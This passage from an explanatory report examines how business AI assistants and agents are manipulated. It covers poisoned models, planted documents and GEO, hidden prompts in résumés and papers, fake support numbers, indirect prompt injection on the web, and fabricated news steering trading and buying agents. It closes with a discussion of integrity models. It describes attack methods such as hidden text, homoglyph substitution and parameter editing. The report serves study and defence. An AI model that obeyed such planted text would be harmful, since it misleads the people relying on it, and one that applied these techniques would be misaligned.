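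Many firms save money by starting from a model someone else has trained. Clinical researchers often do the same, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. An attacker can alter such a model directly, without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters, while its performance on other medical tasks held up. A user who downloaded the altered model and ran a few ordinary tests would have little reason to suspect it.

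Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats to AI developers. At the lender, an employee who can correct loan records could change 11 defaults to "repaid" in an afternoon.

### How exposed is a typical firm?

For a firm that rents a general assistant, poisoned training data is a less immediate danger than a planted document. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* makes the same judgement about medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. If C puts misleading text into its bid, the assistant can read it the same day. If C publishes the text for future training, it has to wait months for a new model, and the firm may sign its payroll contract long before then. C's pages also have to pass the developer's filters, and their effect has to survive later training.

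C also can't easily target one buyer this way, because a poisoned model serves everyone who rents it. That matters less if C wants every buyer to favour it. Because C is small, the web may hold only a few dozen independent pages about it, so its own pages could make up most of what a model learns about it. The company-name trigger also shows that a backdoor in a shared model can target one victim, but an attacker capable of that would probably pursue something more valuable than a payroll contract.

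A firm that trains on its own records is more vulnerable to poisoning than an AI developer because it has far less data, so a few hundred false records can change a prediction. The firm's data comes from its customers, staff and business partners, some of whom benefit directly from what the model predicts. If the firm retrains every month, an attacker's false records take effect soon, and the attacker can try again. For the lender in the example, the people who can write to its loan database are a greater concern than strangers who post on the web.

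## Who is manipulating business AI systems outside the laboratory?

Sellers, job applicants, researchers, fraudsters and a pro-Russian propaganda network have all tried to influence what AI systems tell people, but what they gained is much harder to establish. An attempt does harm only if it changes a system's output, the output changes someone's decision, and the decision causes a loss. In the payroll example, C's planted text would change the assistant's recommendation, which would lead the business to sign the contract and overpay. The public record contains thousands of attempts and a fair number of changed outputs, but very few decisions or losses that anyone has traced to them.

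### Sellers

By September 2025, chatbots were sending people to websites more than 230 million times a month, three times as often as a year earlier, according to the data company Similarweb. *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Mint, cites this figure and reports that a growing number of small and midsize firms pay for favourable mentions in chatbot answers. Providers call this service generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation.

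In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to manipulate AI systems. He published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claims as fact within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. By then Germain's site, several blog posts and a BBC article all mentioned his victory, and it didn't matter that the BBC article called the victory false.

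Germain's first article was an easy test because nothing on the web contradicted it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more careful test on ten AI search services. They invented a concept, posted about it from ordinary accounts on public platforms, and found that eight of the ten services cited the posts within a week. One article on a site that a service already cited often had more effect than over 20 posts on sites it rarely cited. Articles on the researchers' own WordPress site went uncited for a week, even after 40 posts, so Germain's success with a personal website may not be typical. The services mostly did not cite the researchers' posts on other topics, as Southern (2026) points out in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

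Liu and colleagues also paid a vendor $14 for the service, and the vendor published 13 posts about a fabricated research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. One AI search service cited a post within an hour, and its answer contained marker phrases that had never appeared in its earlier answers on the topic. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

The largest operation on record is in China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way and found 3,755 on three platforms. The 1,985 accounts they examined closely had published about 466,000 apparent promotions. Most were for ordinary products, but health products made up 17 per cent of the promotions for lesser-known clients and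 financial services 14 per cent. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, they had a median of nine followers, so few people were reading them directly.

Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants the kind of question a buyer would ask and traced the pages they cited. At least 4.5 per cent of those pages came from accounts in the network. The share rose to 20 per cent when the researchers also counted copies on other sites and every page that named the client, which would include some genuine coverage. In a separate test on eight assistants, 52 per cent of answers named the network's client and 68 per cent named a leading brand in the same category. The researchers had no measurements from before the campaigns, so they cannot say how many clients the assistants would have named anyway.

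One case comes closer to showing cause and effect. Asked to rank road bikes in three runs, Baidu's Wenxin assistant twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The case documents an attempt and a changed output, but nobody has reported how many people bought the bike.

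### How search companies and regulators responded

In May 2026 Google revised a sentence in its spam policy to cover attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Gizmodo reported that the sentence had not previously mentioned AI. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* presents the change as a clarification of existing rules. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results, and Google finds them through automated systems and some human review.

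Google may have started acting before it changed the wording. A popular GEO tactic is for a company to publish a list of the best firms in its field and put itself first. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the search consultant Lily Ray found that many sites using such lists lost most of their gains after Google's updates in January 2026. Ray later examined 100 searches for the best business product or service of some kind, on three dates between April and June. HighDegree's *Why Your Listicle Might Be Helping Competitors Win* summarises her results: Google still cited the lists about as often as before, but 69 per cent of the time it recommended a different company from the one that wrote the list. If supplier C published a list of the best payroll providers with itself first and B second, the list might lead Google to recommend B.

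That is encouraging, but it covers one company's search product and one easily recognised tactic. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to detect low-credibility sources, but gave no results.

In China, a national consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against misuse of AI, and named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning. (In the terms used here it is planted content, since the assistants find the articles by searching.)

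### Where marketing ends

Google encourages technical clarity and content that visitors find satisfying, but its spam policy prohibits sites from hiding text from people solely to manipulate search engines.

People in the trade disagree about which marketing tactics count as manipulation. Lily Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, counts self-promotional lists among the most effective ways to influence AI answers. In BuzzStream's *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray*, she adds that these lists have tricked language models, and that Google would regard much of what her profession calls tactics as spam. The Wall Street Journal column takes a more relaxed view, that a chatbot's top recommendation is probably a worthwhile option even if someone paid to put it there. Opinion is also split on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that make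 an assistant remember a company. Microsoft treats them as poisoning, while the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), places them in the tradition of search engine optimisation.

Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising. The argument over tactics overlooks why this disclosure matters. A person who opens C's list of the best payroll providers can see that C wrote it and will discount it accordingly, but an assistant may pass on the ranking without mentioning the author. A page that would fool no human reader can therefore still mislead a buyer. A useful test is whether the recommendation would still persuade anyone if the answer named its author and the company that paid for it. Most of the articles in the Chinese network would fail this test, since the accounts concealed both.

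### Job applicants

Some job applicants put text in their résumés that a person can't see but screening software can read. The New York Times reported two figures in October 2025. Greenhouse, a recruitment software company, estimated that 1 per cent of the résumés it handled in the first half of that year contained a hidden prompt. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 per cent of those it scanned with AI. The figures probably differ largely because hidden text is a broader category than hidden prompts. A hidden prompt tells the model to rate the applicant highly, but hidden text also includes invisible lists of keywords, which applicants used on simpler screening software long before language models.

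Employers have reacted by checking for hidden text, and some recruiters reject any applicant they catch. A few applicants credit the trick with getting them interviews, but each sent too few applications to rule out luck. The effect of these well-documented attempts on hiring is therefore unclear.

### Authors of research papers

Some busy academic reviewers hand their work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, posted online before peer review, that contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to give a positive review. The instructions were in white or tiny text, and the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The researcher Zhicheng Lin soon counted 18 such papers.

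One author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. Another author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended it as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, declared that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct.

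The conference then used the same technique for its 2026 meeting. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that told any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers because a reviewer connected with each one had agreed not to use AI and then submitted a review containing the phrases. This is good evidence that hidden text changes real reviews. However, getting a model to include an odd phrase is easier than getting it to praise a weak paper, and nobody has shown that hidden text got any of the papers Nikkei found a better review or a place at a conference.

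### Fraudsters

The clearest case with a reported victim is that of Alex Rivlin, who runs a property business in Las Vegas. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that he searched Google for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one in Google's AI answer. The person who picked up knew enough about the company's shuttle service to sound genuine. Rivlin gave his credit card details and later noticed suspicious charges.

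Here a false output led to a decision and then to fraudulent charges. But whoever posted the fake service number may not have had an AI system in mind, because criminals were posting such numbers to catch search engine users years before AI answers existed.

Later cases look more deliberate. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that the AI search service Perplexity had given a scam call centre's number to someone who asked how to book an Emirates flight. The scammers had planted the number on sites that anyone can post to, such as YouTube and Yelp, and had broken into government and university sites to add it there too. Tang and colleagues also found accounts in China that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, but excluded them from their study as a separate operation.

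The known victims are consumers, but office workers routinely do the same search. An employee who can't log in to the payroll software may well ask an assistant for the supplier's support number, and would expect whoever answers to ask for account details.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human visitors and are awkward to navigate, so the group suggested in February 2025 that they might be intended mainly for the software that collects text for AI models. The group called this "LLM grooming".

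A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of 450 answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Because two thirds of the prompts encouraged a false answer, the 33 per cent figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

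Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in an audit for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. Across four chatbots, 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Most of the references appeared in answers about claims that few reputable outlets had covered. The researchers attributed this to "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce, and concluded that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

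The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined a wider set of Russian state-linked sources in October 2025. These sources appeared in 18 per cent of answers about the war in Ukraine. They appeared in a little over 10 per cent of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to questions designed to extract pro-Russian material. This supports the view that question wording explains part of NewsGuard's high figure.

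Data voids and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations, though, because a void causes harm only if someone has put something misleading in it. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it is targeting chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues' results do undermine the idea that the sheer volume of articles has skewed the models' answers about the war in general. The cited links also suggest that the articles reached the chatbots through live web search, and they don't show that training on the articles changed any model. None of the audits checked whether the answers influenced decisions or caused losses.

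Good sources are scarce for many business questions too, and assistants often use weak ones. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists for roughly 67 per cent of its recommendations.

### Scans for hidden instructions

Three groups published searches of the web for hidden instructions in 2026. Their results are hard to compare, because each counted something different.

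| | Academic scan | Google | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, plus targeted searches | Monthly web archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Pages in the company's own security data |
| Method | Search for 3,963 known phrases, then validation with manual review | Search for known phrases, sorting by Gemini, then human review | Detections, which researchers sorted by apparent intent |
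| Prevalence | About 8 pages per million | Not published | Not published |
| Most relevant result | About 10% of instructions tried to manipulate reputation | Malicious instructions rose 32% in three months | 8.1% promoted malicious sites in search |

The academic scan is the only one that supports an estimate of prevalence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages in the main archive, or 0.0008 per cent of the addresses searched. Targeted searches of other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Nearly all of them came from a few templates, and about 87 per cent were invisible to people viewing the pages.

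How much of this was malicious depends on what one counts. Khodayari and colleagues classed 58 per cent of the instructions as disruption, a category they consider offensive. But most of these told the AI to produce rubbish, such as random numbers, and site owners annoyed at companies that copy their pages probably wrote many of them. Under NIST's definitions that would be an attack on availability at most. Other instructions openly asked AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. The 1,521 instructions that tried to manipulate reputations come closest to integrity attacks. They include 1,040 that promoted content or products and 48 that promoted job candidates. The count for job candidates is low because the researchers searched web pages, while applicants send most résumés directly to employers.

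The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, with each page presented in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models that received only the plain text obeyed 8 per cent of the time, since removing the page's code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Proprietary models obeyed in 0.6 per cent of runs.

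The 32 per cent increase Google found between November 2025 and February 2026 was in its malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google put instructions that promote a business in a separate category and published no trend for them, so the increase does not cover sellers like C. Google also gave no underlying counts, and judged most of what it found to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

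Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The effort suggests that the scammer expected an AI to review the ad. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-checking system. Its other examples include a spa's attempt to get only positive reviews and a personal website with instructions for hiring software to call its owner extremely qualified.

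### The limits of the record

All three scans can miss the more effective kind of manipulation. A search for known phrases finds crude instructions but misses a false claim in a plausible article. Tang and colleagues needed a paid order and months of account histories to identify the network they studied, because each article looked normal by itself. A site can also show hidden text only to AI systems and serve a clean page to the archive's crawler. The scans also exclude private documents and most social media.

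Other pressures lead published accounts to exaggerate the threat. In a heading, Palo Alto Networks calls the glasses advertisement the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but its article reports no successful bypass and promotes products that protect against such attacks. AI News (2026) cited Google's findings to warn that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had found mostly low-skill attempts and had not measured whether any succeeded. GEO vendors also have a reason to exaggerate, because they sell the ability to change AI answers.

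Forcepoint, another security vendor, noticed the same templates on several unrelated sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found the same kind of repetition, which supports Forcepoint's observation. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

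These two errors don't cancel out, because vendors and headlines mostly exaggerate how well the visible attempts work, while the missing cases are the ones nobody noticed. If C put misleading text in its bid and the firm uploaded the file to its own document store, no scan of the public web would find it.

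## Do people and automated systems act on corrupted answers?

If C's misleading bid changes the assistant's recommendation, the purchasing manager may still check the recommendation and choose B. Alternatively, a program may draft C's contract before anyone does.

### How often people say they check

Surveys of how often people check AI output disagree widely, and most come from companies with something to sell. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, and 35 per cent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that 40 per cent said they review it every time, and that about 59 per cent of the respondents were not yet using AI at work. Either many non-users guessed what they would do, or the 35 per cent describes only the 400 or so respondents who did use AI.

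The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Most employees admitted using AI results at work without checking the facts, according to Desmarais (2025). Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators, surveyed about 400 engineers and students, and nearly nine in ten said they verify AI output before relying on it, Allwork.Space reports. Engineers may check more often because mistakes in their work can have legal and safety consequences.

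Executives seem to trust AI but also want its recommendations justified. In a survey by SAP, which sells AI software, 74 per cent of executives had more confidence in AI's insights than in advice from colleagues or friends, and 44 per cent would let AI override a decision they had planned (Shein, 2025, *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*). Yet in a 2026 survey of chief executives by Dataiku, another AI vendor, only 4 per cent never asked for a justification of an AI recommendation.

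Asking for a justification is a weak check against an integrity attack, because the assistant will base its case for C on the same text that misled it. Surveys also rely on self-reports, and few employees like to admit carelessness.

### What people do with wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to advice from an AI that sometimes argued for wrong answers. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

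The advisor was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question. It combines three experiments with a total of 671 students but omits some conditions.

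| Fifth question | Students learned the correct answers? | Switched, if the advisor had been right so far | Switched, if it had been wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

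In the last two rows, every switch was from a right answer to a wrong one, and the students had started out 95 per cent confident on average. The first two rows make the effect look larger than it is, because the students in them were unsure and about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of a bad advisor. Without that feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance). Business advice usually resembles the rows without feedback, because the firm will not know for months whether C runs payroll well and will never find out how B would have done.

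This happened even though the instructions warned students that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Every student who talked with the advisor got this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little. Reasons made false advice more persuasive. On questions students were sure about, a bare message giving the "correct answer" changed 17 per cent of answers, while a conversation changed 42 per cent. Jones and colleagues did not test citations. A link to a source would let a manager check a claim, but in the payroll case the source could be C's own website.

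Knowledge gave students some protection. The surer they were of an answer, the less often they gave it up. On the first question, before it had a track record, the advisor persuaded 84 per cent of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Students who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were best able to resist.

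Students who received feedback recognised that a bad advisor was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deceiving them. A manager who catches a bad recommendation may likewise assume it was an ordinary AI mistake and not look for planted text.

These results probably overstate the danger for a careful buyer. The students had five minutes and could not look anything up. The AI also tried hard to persuade them, whereas a payroll assistant would only present a comparison table with C at the top.

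Other experiments gave people wrong advice without trying to persuade them of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. They were therefore slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, but because most of the advice was correct, two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. Richer interfaces did not improve people's judgement. People in one condition followed more of the correct advice than people in another (77 against 68 per cent) but caught fewer of the errors (35 against 44 per cent).

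*AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) reports that the 1,372 participants in a Wharton School experiment followed wrong AI answers about 80 per cent of the time. Their confidence rose even when half the answers were deliberately wrong.

### Agents that buy

When a buying agent can choose a seller and pay without approval, nobody can override its choice first. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation, had AI agents look for a restaurant or contractor that met a customer's needs at the lowest price. Businesses' descriptions could include fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or injected instructions. The researchers compared the payments businesses received with these descriptions to the payments they received with honest ones.

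The manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the strongest injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. Fake awards and reviews also won the manipulator extra business, particularly from the small models.

Sellers could also exploit the agents without lying. The agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. If the firm used such an agent to choose its payroll supplier, C could gain more by replying quickly than by inventing an award.

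Ordinary sales language can also change what an agent buys. In one test in *AgentLAB* (2026), a shopping agent told to be frugal chose nearly the cheapest option without interference. After the researchers planted persuasive lines in search results and product pages, such as a claim that premium products last three times as long, it chose options that cost two to three times as much. In one example, it had seen a price of $13.71 but picked a shirt at $49.99. The planted text never changed the agent's instructions. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier test environment, ABxLab, in which changes to ratings, product order and short persuasive texts shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts.

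An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in what it reads may also ignore a warning that would have saved its owner money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) simulated an online marketplace scam in which the same model played both the seller and the buyer. In one conversation, the model playing the seller dropped its role and warned the buyer not to send money before receiving the item. The buyer dismissed the warning as an injection attack and paid. In 35 conversations, buyers played by a model called Muse reasoned this way about such warnings.

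### Agents that trade

Trading agents are useful test subjects because researchers can replay real share prices and measure losses in money. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave fabricated news about 15 US stocks to a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The agent repeated its original decision in all 150 runs without an attack. Fabricated information changed the decision in 62 per cent of runs, while injected instructions did so in 14 per cent.

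A false report that the company's chief executive had been arrested changed the decision on every stock in every test. In a smaller test on one stock, the same claim had no effect if it lacked either its source or its urgent wording. Five of the most effective attacks succeeded in 65 per cent of tests against GPT-4o-mini and still succeeded in 45 per cent against GPT-5, a stronger model.

Wang and Saxena then ran the agent on six stocks over two months, with a separate $10,000 for each, and fed it false stories throughout. False good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than accounts that were not attacked, mainly because one stock that the agent kept buying did very well. False bad news left them $309 worse off. The owner's gain or loss therefore depended on how stock prices moved, even though the attacker controlled which way the agent traded.

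Two other simulations found clearer losses. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) ran an agent through one month of real share prices. The agent returned 7.8 per cent without news, 11.6 per cent with genuine news and 5.3 per cent with fake news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, returned 5.8 per cent with the fake news and had much smaller swings, partly because it kept most of its money in cash. One month is too short to say much about typical losses, and the simulation ignored trading fees.

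Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, used a longer period. Their trading system combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines, and earned 19.2 per cent over 14 months when nobody interfered. The researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day and ran the whole period again, repeating this for each stock and each day with news. They tried two changes that a human reader would not see:

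- Swapping letters in the company's name for identical-looking ones from another alphabet made the model fail to recognise the company. This cut the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average.
- Adding invisible text about losses and layoffs made good news look bad. This cut the return by 3.2 points on average.

The most damaging one-day attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, nearly the whole profit, but an attack on another stock one day later raised it by 4.6. Replacing the original model, FinBERT, with OpenAI's o3 reduced the average effect to less than one point. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the system usually stayed profitable, so its owner would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

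These losses may be overstated. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that agents using two different models earned just as much without headlines, or with another stock's headlines. It also found that news can seem to predict the next day's prices when a simulation matches headlines to prices by date, but that this effect disappears when the simulation releases each headline at its real publication time. Rizvani and colleagues used daily news scores and daily prices, so their system may have got more value from headlines than a real trader would, which would also exaggerate the losses from corrupted headlines. The experiments are good evidence that false news changes trades, but much weaker evidence of how much money it costs.

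### How one error becomes several sources

A false answer can affect later decisions too. Suppose the purchasing manager files the assistant's comparison in the firm's document store as "Payroll supplier review". Three months later, someone in finance asks a second AI system whether C could also handle pension payments. The system retrieves the review and cites it. The review's claim that C is the most reliable supplier came from C's bid, but it now appears to be the firm's own finding.

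If the colleague looks for confirmation, they will seem to find plenty. C's bid, the comparison site that C secretly owns and the internal review all agree, but all three come from C.

An example shows why the shared origin matters. Suppose the colleague starts with even odds that C is reliable, and an honest source is four times as likely to call C reliable when it is as when it isn't. Three independent sources that call C reliable would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If two of them copied the third, the odds would be only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If C wrote the original, the odds should stay even, because C would call itself reliable either way.

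People acted on false information long before language models existed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts how a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. News services had repeated the release, so a trader looking for a second source could easily have found the same false story again.

AI systems that combine several opinions can have the same problem. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt two leading AI forecasting systems and added one fabricated news article per question to the archive the systems searched. In one system, ten agents research each question separately and a supervisor combines their forecasts. The agents all search the same archive, so their forecasts are not independent. On stock questions, this system found the fabricated article in 88 per cent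 of runs, compared with 17 per cent for a simple forecaster that searched only once.

More thorough research therefore made the system more likely to find the fake article. On political questions, the article reversed 63 per cent of the system's forecasts that had pointed the other way, compared with 31 per cent of the simple forecaster's. On stocks, it reversed 33 per cent for both. In a separate test, genuine articles in the same position changed forecasts only a third as often, so the systems were not just reacting to an extra document. The supervisor detected the weak sourcing but had no rule for acting on it.

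Wang and Saxena tested whether a false story passes from one trading agent to the next. They arranged the agents in three ways, and in each the story appeared in an intermediate agent's output. When the agents debated as equals, attacks changed the final trade in 74 per cent of runs. When a trader agent weighed reports from several analyst agents, attacks succeeded in only 9 per cent. The false story was still in the analysts' reports, though, and a system that later used those reports as sources could pick it up.

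These experiments cover parts of the process, but none follows a false claim all the way from a filed AI summary, through a second system that cites it, to a decision that costs a firm money.

### One large decision or thousands of small ones

Firms usually review decisions such as a payroll contract. In Dataiku's survey, 51 per cent of chief executives said they keep people involved in business-critical decisions, and over a third said that AI recommends while humans approve. The experiments on human advice are the most relevant evidence here, but they leave out much of what a real review involves. A purchasing team has weeks to decide, can phone B's customers, and may include someone who has used C before. It should do better than a student given five minutes in an experiment, provided it checks more than the documents the assistant has read.

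Small decisions rarely get that attention. The wholesaler in the earlier loss calculation makes 40 purchasing decisions a day, and spending five minutes on each would take over three hours. Many firms already leave such work to agents. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a Harris Poll for Dataiku in which 86 per cent of 800 senior executives said they rely on AI agents for daily workflows. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, in which nearly 90 per cent said agents play some part in their organisation's decisions but only 66 per cent said they trust them. Neither survey shows how many of these agents can spend money without approval.

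Tests of buying and trading agents are the closest evidence on small, automated decisions. As with planted documents, results depended heavily on the model, and false facts often worked where crude instructions failed.

One advantage of repeated decisions is that their results come in quickly. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of students gave up a correct answer to follow a consistently wrong advisor when they had no feedback, compared with 21 per cent when they had it. A wholesaler can get similar feedback by comparing what its agent paid with what the goods were worth, but someone has to take the time to do this.

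Averages can hide an attack. Zhang and Stadie found that the fabricated articles barely changed a forecaster's average accuracy. The forecaster was right more often when the outcome the attacker favoured occurred and wrong more often when it did not, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A wholesaler that tracks only how often its agent makes a bad purchase could also miss an attack. It would need to check whether the bad purchases keep favouring the same supplier.

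## Does the confidentiality, integrity and availability model cover these attacks?

Suppose supplier C falsely claims on its own website that B's payroll system failed three times last year. The firm's assistant reads the page and recommends C. C is free to edit its own website, and the assistant has permission to read it. Nobody has altered the firm's files, the model or the answer. If integrity only means that nobody changes data without permission, this attack doesn't violate it, even though the firm gets a corrupted answer.

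Security writers disagree about whether the triad covers these attacks. Some think it already does, while others want to widen integrity to include accuracy in general or add new goals to the original three. The definition matters in practice because firms tend to give their security teams whatever counts as a security failure and assign no one to the rest.

### Unauthorised change

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sorted security violations into three kinds that match today's confidentiality, integrity and availability model. An intruder can, without authorisation, read information, change it, or stop others from using it.

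In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorised" more broadly than people often do now. They counted a change as unauthorised if it went against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and the intruder could be a legitimate user of the system. The button on C's blog made the assistant save a note saying the employee trusts C. The software allowed the assistant to save notes, so saving this one broke no access rule. But the notes belong to the employee, who did not want this one, so the change was unauthorised in the 1975 sense. C's false web page was not unauthorised in this sense, because C controls that page and changed nothing that belonged to the firm.

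Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a narrow view of security is dangerous, because a mechanism that nobody can defeat may give its owners false confidence in the whole system if the attacker has another way in. Definitions based on permission still remained common. In *Information Security*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) began a textbook chapter with a definition from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff that covers unauthorised access, unauthorised modification and denial of service.

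### Biba's rule against reading untrusted data

Kenneth Biba defined integrity by behaviour rather than permission while working at MITRE, a research non-profit, on a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. In his *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a system has integrity if people can trust it to follow a "well-defined code of behavior". The code need not be a good one. If the firm tells its assistant to pick the cheapest supplier and it does, the assistant has integrity, even if the firm would be wiser to consider security too.

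An attacker can make a system violate its code of behavior without tampering with it directly. Biba listed supplying false data as one of the threats, and compared a direct attack to a stabbing and an indirect one to poisoning someone's food. C's web page is an indirect attack.

Biba's strictest policy gives each piece of data an integrity level, according to how much damage its sabotage could do. Each program also gets a level, which depends on how far its user can be trusted and what the program needs to do. If i(x) is the level of x, a program s may

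- read data d only if i(d) ≥ i(s), and
- change data d only if i(d) ≤ i(s).

Suppose the firm's supplier records are at level 3, the assistant at level 2 and public web pages at level 1. The assistant may read the supplier records but not change them, and it may not read web pages. If a program s reads d₁ and then writes to d₂, the two rules give i(d₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(d₁). The same holds for every further step in a chain of programs, so information from a low level can never reach data at a higher one.

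This policy would have stopped C, but it would also have stopped the assistant from looking up anyone's prices online. Biba acknowledged that the policy makes much of a system's data inaccessible to a program, and described some milder policies.

Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. After reading C's page, the assistant would drop from level 2 to level 1 and could no longer edit a draft contract at level 2. Biba found this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to files it needs until it is restarted.

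A variant of the low-water mark records, for each file, the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it, but blocks nothing. The "Payroll supplier review" that the purchasing manager filed in the earlier example would carry C's level 1 despite its official title, so a second AI system could detect that it was not an independent source.

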